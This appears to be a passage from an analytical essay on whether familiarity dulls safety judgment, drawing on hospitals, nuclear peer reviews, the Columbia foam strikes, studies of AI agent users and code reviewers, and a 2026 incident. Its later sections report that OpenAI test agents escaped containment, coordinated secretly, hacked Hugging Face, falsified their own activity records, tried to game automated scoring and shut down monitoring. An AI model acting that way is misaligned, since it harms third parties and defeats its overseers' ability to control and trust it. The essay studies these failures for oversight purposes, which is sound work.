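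*Anesthesia Care Handovers and Risk of Adverse Outcomes* found no such association in 140,754 cases. The estimated odds ratio for death or serious complications was 0.957 per additional handover (95% confidence interval 0.895 to 1.022), so the data are compatible with anything from about 10% lower odds to about 2% higher odds.

These studies measure the net effect of relief. If it prevented ten injuries and caused ten others, it would appear to make no difference in patients' outcomes. The results don't support the idea that replacing a tired judge with a fresh one reliably makes patients safer, and two of the three suggest that the harm from lost context may outweigh the benefit of freshness. A laboratory that replaced its incident reviewers every few months would face the same trade-off, which it could partly avoid by adding a new reviewer while keeping the old one.

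### Visiting reviewers at nuclear plants

Nuclear operators bring in reviewers from other plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends an Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) to countries that request one. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), whose members run nuclear plants, organizes peer reviews.

Under the IAEA's *OSART Guidelines* (2022), two IAEA staff lead the team. The reviewers should have at least ten years' experience in the nuclear field, including five as a supervisor or manager in the area they review. Nobody from the host country or with a conflict of interest may take part. The reviewers know the industry well and are new only to the plant, much like an experienced Florida inspector visiting a restaurant for the first time.

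The visit lasts about two and a half weeks. The reviewers tour the plant to form a first impression, then read documents, interview staff and watch them work. Each afternoon they agree on the day's facts with their counterparts at the plant, then discuss their concerns as a team. In each finding, they must identify a basic problem, the agreed facts behind it and its possible effect on safety, and they must base the finding on a published IAEA safety standard. The team issues either a recommendation, saying what the plant "should" achieve, or a suggestion, saying what it "should consider."

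This procedure separates noticing from rating better than the hospital reviews do, because the plant and the team settle the facts before the team decides how much they matter. It also produces something close to the proposed comparison. Before the visit, the plant assesses itself against the same standards. If it declares a problem, it labels the problem a recommendation or a suggestion, depending on its significance for safety. The visiting team then forms its own opinion of it.

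The IAEA could compare the plants' labels with the teams' first opinions to see whether insiders rate problems that both sides agree exist as less serious than the visitors do. The comparison would be flawed because plants choose which problems to declare, and probably declare the ones they already take seriously. The visitors also see the plant's label before they form an opinion. The two sides must also agree on the final label, so the published reports would leave out many of their disagreements.

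An OSART cannot compel a plant to do anything. It is neither a regulatory inspection nor an audit, and it isn't meant to judge the plant's overall safety, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews*. A smaller team usually returns 12 to 18 months later. If the plant has made too little progress on a significant number of problems, the IAEA recommends that the country invite it back again. The report becomes public after 90 days unless the country objects.

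WANO has somewhat more leverage. Nuclear Engineering International reports that WANO's reviews began as a voluntary pilot in 1991 and that members must now host them. WANO has moved towards reviewing each plant every four years, with a follow-up after two. For new plants, WANO's *Pre-Operational Safety Reviews* (2025) advises operators to correct any safety-significant gap before the reactor's first chain reaction. But WANO keeps its review results on a members-only website, so outsiders can't easily check whether a plant acted on them.

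The number of accidents these reviews prevent is hard to estimate. Nuclear Engineering International counted more than 500 WANO reviews, covering nearly every operating plant, so there are almost no unreviewed plants for comparison. Serious accidents are also very rare. A plant can show at a follow-up visit that it solved the problems the reviewers named, but this does not establish that the reviewers named the right problems.

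Some reviewers also become familiar with a site through follow-up visits. The IAEA sends one to four members of the original team back to the plant for consistency. They understand the earlier findings, but they may also want to find that their own advice worked. Ball and colleagues found that inspections of medical device plants predicted recalls less well as an investigator got to know the plant. This is a reason to include at least one new person on the second visit.

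### How foam strikes became routine

Before the loss of the shuttle Columbia, NASA had come to rate debris strikes as less serious over time. Foam insulation broke off the external fuel tank during Columbia's launch on January 16, 2003, and made a hole in the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces how NASA had handled debris damage since the first shuttle flight. The original design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the shuttle.

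Many of the largest pieces came from the bipod ramp, a wedge of foam where the tank attaches to the shuttle. At first, NASA recorded each known loss from the ramp as an in-flight anomaly, which meant someone had to solve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch.

| Flight | Date | What happened | NASA's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-1 | April 1981 | Debris damaged the heat shield, and NASA replaced over 300 tiles | Engineers said they would have struggled to approve the flight had they known |
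| STS-7 | June 1983 | First known loss of bipod foam | Anomaly closed after tile repairs, with no reference to fixing the foam |
| STS-42 | January 1992 | Debris hit the tiles 159 times | Next flight launched before NASA had closed the anomaly |
| STS-50 | June 1992 | Largest area of tile damage in shuttle history | One office called it an accepted risk, another said it was no safety issue |
| STS-56 | April 1993 | Damage across a large area of tiles | "In family" |
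| STS-112 | October 2002 | Bipod foam gouged the insulation on a booster | No anomaly, only an instruction to find the cause |

Under NASA's definitions, familiarity with a problem was a reason for reassurance. An "in family" problem was one that NASA had experienced, analyzed and understood before. An "accepted risk" was supposed to come from circumstances unlikely to recur, but the board found that bipod foam had come off on about one in ten of the flights with usable images.

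The decision after STS-112 comes closest to a disagreement about severity alone. The group that analyzed launch photographs recommended recording the foam loss as an anomaly. The managers knew that the foam had hit a booster, but they decided not to record it as one. They assigned engineers to find the cause, with a deadline after the next launch, and later postponed the deadline until after Columbia's flight.

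Both sides were insiders, so long exposure alone cannot explain why they disagreed. The board concluded that managers "had become conditioned over time" to see foam as no threat to a flight. It also found that the schedule for building the International Space Station appeared to have influenced the decision. NASA headquarters had sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the deadline. The managers' lower rating could reflect normalization of deviance, pressure to launch, or both.

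They also had poor evidence about the risk. NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99% probability that the ramp would not shed foam, from a selective count of earlier flights. That implies about a 2% chance of at least one foam loss in two flights, whereas the board's rate of one in ten implies 19%.

Forgetting seems to have contributed too. In 1988, debris knocked a tile off the shuttle Atlantis, and a thick aluminum plate that happened to be underneath may have prevented a hole. Mission control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera in orbit. Fourteen years later, managers chose not to have Columbia's crew inspect theirs, which the board took as a sign of poor institutional memory.

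NASA had also failed to notice some of the losses. When the board made it re-examine all available images, reviewers found two unrecorded losses of bipod foam on earlier flights, out of seven known cases. But the reviewers knew what had destroyed Columbia and exactly where to look, so their success is only weak evidence for the value of fresh eyes.

### Outside reviews of the shuttle

NASA had arranged an independent review three years before the accident. In 1999, after problems during another launch, it asked Henry McDonald, the director of its Ames Research Center, to lead a team from NASA, its contractors and the Defense Department. Rothenberg, then NASA's head of space flight, explains in *Space Shuttle Independent Assessment Team Report to the Associate Administrator* that he wanted a perspective from aviation outside the shuttle program.

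*Statement of Henry McDonald on appearing before the CAIB* (McDonald, 2003) reports that an outside team made more than 90 findings about the shuttle. NASA set deadlines for the team's recommendations, and Rothenberg listed 37 that needed solutions within four more flights. The foam problem was still unsolved in 2003. An outside team can give managers a long list of problems, but the managers still decide which ones matter most, and familiarity may have dulled their judgment.

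The Columbia board therefore wanted independent reviewers to have authority as well as access. According to NASA's follow-up team, the board described a technical authority with complete control over requirements and exceptions to them, and a separate safety organization with authority over all levels of safety oversight. An engineer in the technical authority could refuse an exception, whereas McDonald's team could only make recommendations.

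NASA already had safety staff whose job was to question such decisions. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found, in its chapter on the agency's safety culture, that these staff often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, even though the Challenger commission had criticized a similarly "silent" safety system. Reviewers who work permanently alongside a program can come to accept its decisions too readily.

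Outsiders can also distort priorities. According to an assessment published by SpaceRef, NASA endorsed the Columbia board's recommendations before comparing them with the risks it was already tracking. A foam strike had just killed seven people, but another risk on NASA's list might have deserved the money more. Similarly, a newcomer who rates the latest incident as very serious may not know what other risks worry the veterans.

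### Why a red team is not a neutral comparison group

A red team is a group that an organization asks to attack its own system or plan, to find weaknesses before an enemy exploits them or they cause an accident. At an AI laboratory, members might try to get a model to help with a crime or evade its monitoring, and they succeed if the model does so.

A red team's instructions affect its threshold for flagging incidents, so its ratings may not be a good substitute for newcomers' ratings in the proposed test, even if its members come from outside the company. In the earlier example, a veteran who considered a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm should flag an incident at a likelihood ratio above 1.9. Someone hired to find faults may reasonably consider a miss 100 times as bad. She should then flag anything above 0.19, including evidence that is five times as likely to come from a harmless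 incident as from a serious one.

Her lower threshold would be correct for her job and would not show whether the veterans had become habituated. OSART reviewers have a milder version of the same bias because their main task is to find gaps, although the IAEA also asks them to record good practices. Red-team members may not be newcomers either, since someone who provokes models into misbehaving every day has probably seen more misbehavior than most of the laboratory's staff.

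Researchers can measure the effect of the instructions by giving both sets to both groups. Suppose the average ratings of the deleted log came out like this.

| | Told to rate the incident neutrally | Told to look for faults |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Newcomers | 2.5 | 3.5 |

A laboratory that compared veterans given neutral instructions with newcomers told to act as a red team would find a gap of 1.5 points. The difference in instructions would account for one point, and habituation, knowledge, selection and personal stakes could account for only the remaining half point.

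## Users and code reviewers of AI agents

Two 2026 studies come closer to the proposed test than the evidence from restaurants or hospitals, because their participants judged the behavior of AI agents. One asked users to rate failures they had experienced and failures they hadn't. The other followed software developers as they reviewed code written by agents. In both, people with more exposure reacted more mildly. Neither study included safety staff at AI laboratories.

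### Failures that users had lived through

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about agents and sorted them into 23 kinds of failure, from flattering the user to bypassing a security control. They then recruited 73 people, most of whom used agents at least daily. Each participant read definitions of five kinds of failure, each with a scenario of about 150 words. In one scenario, an agent confined to a single folder gives itself permission to change a company configuration file and overwrites it.

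Participants said whether they had experienced that kind of failure and rated its severity from 1 (not at all serious) to 5 (extremely serious). They also rated how likely they were to delegate similar tasks again. The table shows how other participants' ratings differed from those of participants who had experienced the failure.

| Participant's history with the failure | Ratings | Difference in severity | Difference in willingness to delegate |
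|---|---|---|---|
| Had experienced it | 187 | – | – |
| Had not, but found it plausible | 114 | +0.60 | −0.87 |
| Had not, and found it implausible | 64 | +0.84 | −0.98 |

All participants knew agents well, so the newcomers here were new only to a type of failure. A gap of 0.60 is a little over half the distance between "moderately serious" and "very serious."

The differences come from a mixed-effects model, which has roughly this form:

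$$\text{rating} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 P + \beta_2 I + u_{\text{person}} + v_{\text{failure}} + \text{error}$$

P is 1 if the person hadn't experienced the failure but found it plausible, and I is 1 if they found it implausible. The term u is how high the person tends to rate everything, and v is how severe people in general consider this kind of failure. The estimates of β₁ and β₂ for severity are 0.60 and 0.84.

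The u term is the study's main strength. Participants had experienced two or three of their five failures on average, so the same person could be a veteran of some failures and a newcomer to others. An easygoing person gives both kinds low ratings, which by itself creates no gap between veteran and newcomer ratings. The v term accounts for common failures, which tend to be mild. Thirteen of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery had experienced it, compared with one of the 14 who rated leaks of private information, which were among the failures rated most severe. Without v, experienced users would have seemed relaxed partly because they were rating milder failures.

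This protection is incomplete because, with only five ratings per person, the model can't estimate anyone's u precisely, so it pulls each estimate towards the average. If easygoing people report having experienced more failures, the 0.60 will partly reflect their temperament.

### Different questions for the two groups

A bigger problem is that the questionnaire asked the two groups different questions. People who had experienced a failure described the most recent time it had happened to them and rated that instead of the scenario they had just read, answering "how serious was the failure?" Everyone else answered, "How serious would this type of failure be if it happened to you?"

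Suppose an agent deletes a user's log, she restores it within ten minutes, and she rates the episode a 2. If it had never happened to her, she would have had to imagine it. She might have imagined having no backup, and could easily have rated that a 4. The difference between real and imagined episodes could therefore produce the whole gap, even if experience had not changed how seriously she took log deletions.

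The question about delegating again has the same flaw. Experienced users reported how they felt after a real episode, while the others predicted how they would feel. People may overestimate how strongly they would react.

The real episodes were probably also milder than average. A user whose agent quietly bypassed a security control may never have found out, and would then have answered as someone without the experience. Across the 23 kinds of failure, people tended to expect the ones they rated as more severe to be harder to notice (Spearman's ρ = −0.61, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings). A user whose agent wiped a production database may have stopped delegating, and so would not have been included in a study of frequent users.

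People's memory of failures was also poor. When Mittal and colleagues asked participants at the start to describe something that had gone wrong, only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of the kind studied. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery, although most of the people who later rated it said they had experienced it. A laboratory that wants to know how many incidents its staff have seen should check which files they opened instead of asking them.

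Participants could say that a failure had happened to them "once or twice," "several times" or "many times." Habituation should make ratings fall with each increase in frequency, whereas a difference between real and imagined episodes should appear after a single experience. The published comparison combines all three answers, so it doesn't show which pattern occurred.

Mittal and colleagues compare their result to the description–experience gap and also suggest that experienced users worry less because they know practical remedies. People who had experienced a failure more often proposed changing their instructions or checking the agent's work by hand, while those who had only imagined one more often proposed restricting what the agent was allowed to do.

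One participant rated an agent's overstepping of its task as only "slightly serious." The participant had discarded all the agent's changes, redone the work and started reviewing every change before accepting it, "rather than trusting the agent's summary." This is a single example chosen by the researchers, but it shows that someone can give a low severity rating and still become more careful. The study also has no outcome standard for checking the ratings, so it can't show whether the milder ones were more accurate.

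### Four hundred code reviewers

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied decisions that people made in the course of their work. To change a shared program, a coding agent opens a pull request, a proposed change that a developer reviews before it is added. The reviewer can approve it, ask for changes or just comment. The researchers used records from January to July 2025 for public projects on GitHub, where developers share code. They found 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests, with 11,429 reviews in total.

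Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8% when every review counts equally, and from 30.5% to 36.6% when every reviewer does. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so. The median reviewer did 17 reviews, so a rise of six percentage points is about half an extra approval in the later half.

Yu and colleagues also report a larger rise in approval, of 14.5 points. They pooled the reviews into ten groups by how far along each reviewer was, and approval rose from 27.9% in the first group to 42.4% in the last. Much of the difference between 6.7 and 14.5 comes from comparing only the first and last groups. The average for the last five groups is 7.4 points higher than for the first five.

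Pooling reviewers can also make the approval rate rise when no reviewer has changed. For example, a strict reviewer might always approve 20% of pull requests and stop after ten, while a lenient one always approves 50% and reviews a hundred. Their average approval rate is 35% over their first ten reviews, then 50% once only the lenient reviewer is left. Splitting each reviewer's history into tenths avoids this problem, but someone with 200 reviews still counts twenty times as much as someone with ten. The paired figure is more reliable because it compares each reviewer with herself and counts every reviewer once.

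### The comparison with human-written code

If reviewers had become more lenient about everything, they should also have approved more code written by people. Yu and colleagues therefore collected 11,415 reviews of human pull requests from the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 30.7% of agent pull requests and 37.8% of human ones. By June, approval of human pull requests had fallen to 29.1%, and agent pull requests were about 10 points ahead. (The human rate fell further in July, but from only 207 reviews.)

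This makes a general loosening of standards unlikely. But it can't show whether reviewers had grown used to agents or were receiving better code from them, because either would raise approval only for agents' pull requests. The human pull requests may also have changed. If developers increasingly gave easy changes to agents, they would have kept the harder ones, which reviewers approve less readily.

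The comparison is also between whole groups. Of the 728 people who reviewed both kinds of code, only 26 had enough agent reviews in both periods for the researchers to compare each person's earlier and later reviews.

Yu and colleagues fitted a model for each reviewer with both the date and the number of earlier reviews as predictors, to separate the effect of experience from that of time. Approval tended to rise with the number of reviews and hardly changed with the date. They take this as evidence that the change comes from the reviewer rather than from a general trend over the period. But a reviewer's number of earlier reviews rises with the date, so the two effects are very hard to tell apart with 17 reviews.

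Approval rose by 9.1 points for GitHub's Copilot (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 12.3), but the intervals for Devin, Codex and Cursor all included zero. Repetition should dull a reviewer's response to any of the four agents, though far fewer people reviewed Devin, Codex or Cursor often enough to be counted.

### Fewer comments

Yu and colleagues considered three explanations for the rise in approval: reviewers had justifiably learned to trust agents, they were overworked, or they had become habituated and approved by reflex. They favor habituation, possibly made worse by workload, mainly because reviewers also commented less. Between the first and last of the ten groups, average comments on specific lines of code fell 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those with stable rates commented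 about as much as before. The researchers argue that if reviewers had only come to trust the agents, they would have approved more but inspected the code just as closely.

However, the number of comments is a poor measure of inspection, since reviewers often comment because they have found something wrong. Even a reviewer who reads every line will find less to object to in better pull requests, and so will comment less and approve more often. We would therefore expect more approvals to go with fewer comments whether reviewers are inspecting less or the pull requests are better.

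The time data are also inconclusive. The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues think pull requests waited longer in a queue and reviewers spent less time reading them, but the records don't include when reviewers started reading.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, weakens the case further. They expected reviewers' comments to become vaguer and more repetitive as habituation set in. Among the same 400 reviewers, they found the same rise in approval, but the comments hardly changed. Comments averaged 17.6 words in the first group and 17.5 in the last, and those in the last group were about as likely to ask for something specific. Half the comments had 11 words or fewer, so a small decline could have gone undetected.

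The follow-up did find a subtler change. A reviewer's later comments differed in meaning from her earlier ones more than chance would predict, as measured by a language model that represents each comment's meaning as a list of numbers. But projects change, and comments from the same month are often about the same code, so this could happen even if the reviewer's attention hadn't changed. The researchers also trained a classifier to tell from five consecutive comments whether they came from a reviewer's later half. It scored 0.74 on F₁, which counts both missed cases and false alarms, but always answering "later" would have scored 0.71.

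### Better code or a lower standard?

Yu and colleagues concede that they had no measure of code quality and that the rise in approval would be rational if the agents improved. All four agents they compared received updates during 2025. A hypothetical example shows how large the improvement would need to be.

| | Sound pull requests | Sound ones approved | Flawed ones approved | All approved | Flawed and approved, per 100 |
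|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier half | 50% | 50% | 10% | 30% | 5 |
| Later half, better code | 67% | 50% | 10% | 37% | 3 |
| Later half, laxer reviewers | 50% | 54% | 20% | 37% | 10 |

If the share of sound pull requests rose from a half to two-thirds, approval would rise by seven points even if reviewers did not change, and fewer flaws would get through. If the code stayed the same and laxer reviewing caused the same rise in approval, the number of flaws getting through would double. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need a measure of outcomes, such as the number of defects found after each approval. Yu and colleagues call this the cleanest test in their follow-up, but the data set they used has no such records.

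The right remedy also depends on the cause. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, whatever the reason for the rise. But if experienced reviewers approve more because they have learned which of an agent's habits are harmless, rotation would lose that knowledge. Yu and colleagues also suggest showing reviewers their own approval trend beside later defects, which would help in either case.

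### Other evidence on code review

A search in October 2026 found no independent replication that followed individual reviewers. The closest evidence is in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which analyzed public AI research code from 224 organizations, most of them prominent AI developers. Human reviewers wrote fewer and fewer comments per thousand lines of code between early 2024 and mid-2026. This suggests that they were paying less attention, and some of them may have been the kind of people the proposed test would study.

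But the decline also appeared in pull requests with no trace of AI use, which repeated exposure to agent code alone would not explain, though some of these may have contained undisclosed AI code. The typical regular contributor was also submitting 183% more code by the end. If the number of comments stayed the same while code nearly tripled, comments per line would fall by about two-thirds. Reviewers with too much to read would comment less per line even if every problem they saw still worried them.

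Many reviewers report becoming more careful with AI-written code, the opposite of habituation. In a survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 125 of 200 responses described deeper checks of AI-written code, because it can look clean and still be wrong. One developer who used to glance over routine additions now gave them "maximum scrutiny." People may overstate their diligence, but *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a study of project records in which AI-written code went through more rounds of review than human-written code. It also cites evidence that many agent pull requests get no human review, so careful review and no review may both be common.

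*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) collects developers' own explanations. One complains that senior colleagues are "rubber-stamping code that looks idiomatic but hides subtle bugs." The cause in that case is the code's polish, which could mislead a senior developer even on their first day with an agent. Exposure made other developers more alarmed, because they had seen an agent's output vary from run to run and become permanently suspicious. The 15 engineers interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* were also divided. One said that he had become lazy with AI tools and no longer read code line by line.

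Approval rates can also mislead because experienced people supervise agents differently. Anthropic's analysis of its coding agent Claude Code, reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. Experienced users were also more likely to let the agent act without asking for approval. New users did this in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

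Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users tend to check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. The interruptions suggest that many experienced users were still paying attention, although their approvals alone would suggest otherwise. But Anthropic sells the product, and people who had problems with it may have stopped using it before they became experienced. The higher interruption rate also doesn't show that users caught the mistakes that mattered.

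### Fifty tweets in a row

People who label harmful content for a living, or to produce training data for AI, judge the same kind of material many times. In an experiment on hate speech and offensive language, researchers randomly sorted tweets into batches of 50, had each annotator label one batch, and tested five layouts of the task. In all five, annotators were less likely to label a tweet hateful or offensive if it came later in the batch, according to an abstract in Destatis' *Conference on Foundations and Advances of Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024).

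Because the order was random, the later tweets were no milder on average than the earlier ones. Milder material therefore can't explain the result, whereas in code review it is hard to rule out that the agents improved. Selection is also an unlikely cause if annotators finished their batches, because the same people then judged the early and late tweets.

Habituation is only one of the remaining explanations. Annotators may also have become tired, noticed that leaving a tweet unlabeled was quicker, or compared each tweet with the worst ones they had already seen. There is no outcome standard to check the labels against, so the early labels could have been too harsh and the later ones more accurate.

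Small changes to the task can have effects as large as the rise in code approvals. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes earlier work in which annotators labeled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first, but 39.3% when it came after the question about offensive language. If a laboratory reordered its form between last year's severity ratings and this year's, it could easily mistake the effect of the new order for habituation.

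If the decline within a batch came from habituation, an annotator should label more tweets as hateful again after a night's rest. Each annotator labeled only one batch, so the experiment could not test this.

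## The 2026 Hugging Face incident, judged from inside and outside OpenAI

None of these users, code reviewers or annotators had to decide whether to stop an AI system during a risky test. Staff at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, faced that decision in June 2026 and let the test continue. The incident followed two weeks later, but that alone does not show that they had grown used to AI misbehavior.

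In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

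### Who saw what

OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, dates each warning sign. It usually describes what staff did, but only sometimes how they interpreted what they saw.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did | How they read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team noticed an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | No response given | No reading given |
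| June 27 | An alert, which responders traced to a hacking test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop | No reasons given |
| July 5 | An alert after an internal service failed; agents had taken control of the service | Took the service offline, blocked known routes, resumed testing on July 7 | A security incident |
| July 17 | Hugging Face's announcement, a day earlier, that someone had attacked it | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer | A possible risk to OpenAI's own data |
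| July 19 | An alert about unusual internal activity | Investigated and stopped the tests | Unexpected model behavior, with no known link to Hugging Face |
| July 20 | Stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Told Hugging Face | Probably the same incident |

The table omits the break-in of July 11 to 13 because nobody at OpenAI noticed it at the time. The company found out about a week later, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

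Metz and Stone write in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were reaching the internet. More exactly, one team knew, and the technical report doesn't say how worried that team was or whether it told anyone else. *OpenAI's models secretly joined forces months ahead of hacking Hugging Face*, by Eastland, covers an August 5 conference talk about the incident by two OpenAI staff members. They said that the agents' first messages had gone undetected, and that an outage in early July had led the company to discover the agents' route to the internet. The speakers may have been simplifying, or few people at the company may have known about the May sighting.

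The decision on June 27 comes closest to a severity rating. Responders had already connected the alert to the message board and could see that agents were using the board to move around the network, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to be stopped. They may have believed that the agents were still contained, or that such behavior was normal in a hacking test. They may also have doubted that the decision was theirs to make.

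Eight days later, staff reacted much more strongly. They opened a security incident, took the compromised service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the software's developer. Responders had identified the message board on June 27, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about it or grasp the significance of the agents' messages. Staff closed the gap in the software and restarted the tests, and by July 8 agents had found another way out. NASA had similarly repaired damaged tiles without fixing the foam that had hit them.

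This makes it harder to say what an earlier response would have achieved. OpenAI concedes in its report that, in hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response." The Next Web goes further in its headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. If staff had reacted in June as they did in July, they might have gained only a few days.

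Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) report in the New York Times article *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* that two employees emailed top executives months before the attack to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

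### Six days at OpenAI

Three outside investigators visited OpenAI's offices to examine the agents' behavior. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI planned a two-day visit and then invited them back twice, for six days in total.

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for the review, all about the agents, such as how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The agreed dates ran from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the sighting in May. They included June 27, but none of the seven questions covered the decision to let the test continue. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers about the agents and the data. We therefore can't learn from their review why on-call staff acted as they did.

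The incident shows how much a judgment can depend on the available evidence. After the first visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts of agents' work and reported that they couldn't draw confident conclusions. OpenAI later estimated that those transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. By the third visit, they had about 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90%. They learned only then that some agents had successfully falsified parts of the records of their own actions. The investigators were experienced and knew a break-in had happened, while a responder with a single alert had far less information.

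OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the review. The investigators were allowed to say whether OpenAI had removed anything important, but not to describe it, and they said it had not. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

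Critics objected that the team was too small, and that the scope was too narrow because the agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems. Some argued that a review should not count as independent if the company under review can edit it and decide whether to invite the reviewers back. Others objected that the investigators had relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts.

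The review supports some of these objections. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they warn that its summaries may be too charitable. They also say they worried that their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their factual conclusions. This worry probably had little effect on the counts of agents and messages, but it could easily have softened statements about how serious the incident was.

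### What surprised Cotra

Cotra later listed five things that had surprised her, several of which Techdirt quotes in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026). She had expected a few agents to have escaped separately, but found 1,200 in contact with one another. She had expected occasional notes between them, but found more than 70,000 messages and files from less than a week. She had also assumed that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test, but they had already worked out how to produce the answers and were mostly trying to learn how to fool the automatic scoring. She was also surprised by how readily agents took risks to help each other and how hard they tried to alter the records of their actions.

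Cotra judged the incident far more severe than she had expected. She wrote that it felt more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She has studied AI risk for years, so long exposure to the subject doesn't make everyone less alarmed.

However, it doesn't show that outsiders judge the same facts more seriously than insiders do. All five surprises were facts new to her, and she raised her assessment as she learned them. OpenAI's staff had not known most of them in June either. By August both sides had much the same information, and OpenAI was publicly calling the incident a "warning shot for us and the world," according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. A company facing investigations has reasons to sound serious, so this isn't good evidence of what its staff thought. But the public statements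 from August don't show that OpenAI was less alarmed than outsiders were.

### Security specialists and AI safety researchers

Outsiders also disagreed with each other about what kind of incident this was. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of an AI security firm, told the Times that OpenAI's security was about what he would expect from a lab that had grown very fast and focused on beating its competitors. On this reading, OpenAI had neglected ordinary precautions. Other security researchers told the paper they had found flaws that exposed employees' internal communications, and that OpenAI had at first disregarded their reports.

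AI safety researchers paid more attention to what the agents had been willing to do. Stronger containment would have stopped these agents, but it would not change how a more capable model behaves when it finds a gap. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI wrongly treats the problem as mostly prosaic.

The readings from inside and outside OpenAI overlap, as both address security and the models' behavior. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the Times that the company seemed to have very bad security and sloppy training practices, which had given the models this tendency. OpenAI's report has one chapter of lessons for security and another for alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend.

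*OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes two experts who looked at the same evidence of activity, which an independent researcher had traced back to May 13. Tom Hegel, who studies attackers at the security firm SentinelOne, said it matched the agents' known behavior "to a tee." Sydney Von Arx, of an AI safety group, agreed that OpenAI's agents were responsible and called the activity a "clear warning sign." The quotes don't show that Hegel was less worried than Von Arx, because he was identifying the attacker and Von Arx was saying what OpenAI should have concluded.

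Someone can also be alarmed without accepting either reading. Marcus (2026), a longstanding critic of the AI industry, argues in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* that the "so-called rogue agents" did what their programming made them do, but he still wants OpenAI's management replaced.

These differences would affect any comparison of severity ratings. A security specialist might rate the damage to Hugging Face, while a safety researcher might rate what the agents' behavior implies about later models. The first could answer 3 and the second 5 even if they agreed on both questions. A security specialist may also have seen hundreds of break-ins but few misbehaving models, and a safety researcher the reverse, so each may be experienced with one part of the incident and new to the other.

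### Had OpenAI's staff become habituated?

The alert on June 27 may have seemed routine to someone who had seen many similar episodes. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* relays Reuters reports that an agent had earlier left notes on how to get around internal restrictions, and that models had shut down monitoring systems during tests. One employee told TIME that models had escaped from their test environments before, and that staff tried to close the gap each time.

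Yet the employee added that nobody can patch everything a creative AI can do, and so sounds familiar with the problem but hardly relaxed about it. The two employees who emailed the executives were also insiders, as were the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch. Staff also reacted firmly on July 5, after an agent's activity brought down a service.

At OpenAI, most of the agents' steps became visible only when investigators reconstructed them afterwards, so staff can't have come to accept those steps before the disaster. This differs from Vaughan's account of the O-rings, although the dates look a lot like hers, with agents going a little further every few weeks. NASA's engineers examined the damage after each flight and decided to accept it.

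Missing monitoring explains why nobody saw the break-in. According to The Decoder, models under evaluation ran on a separate system that OpenAI did not monitor by default. OpenAI says its current system, which checks models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Missing monitoring doesn't explain June 27, when the monitoring did raise an alarm and responders found the cause.

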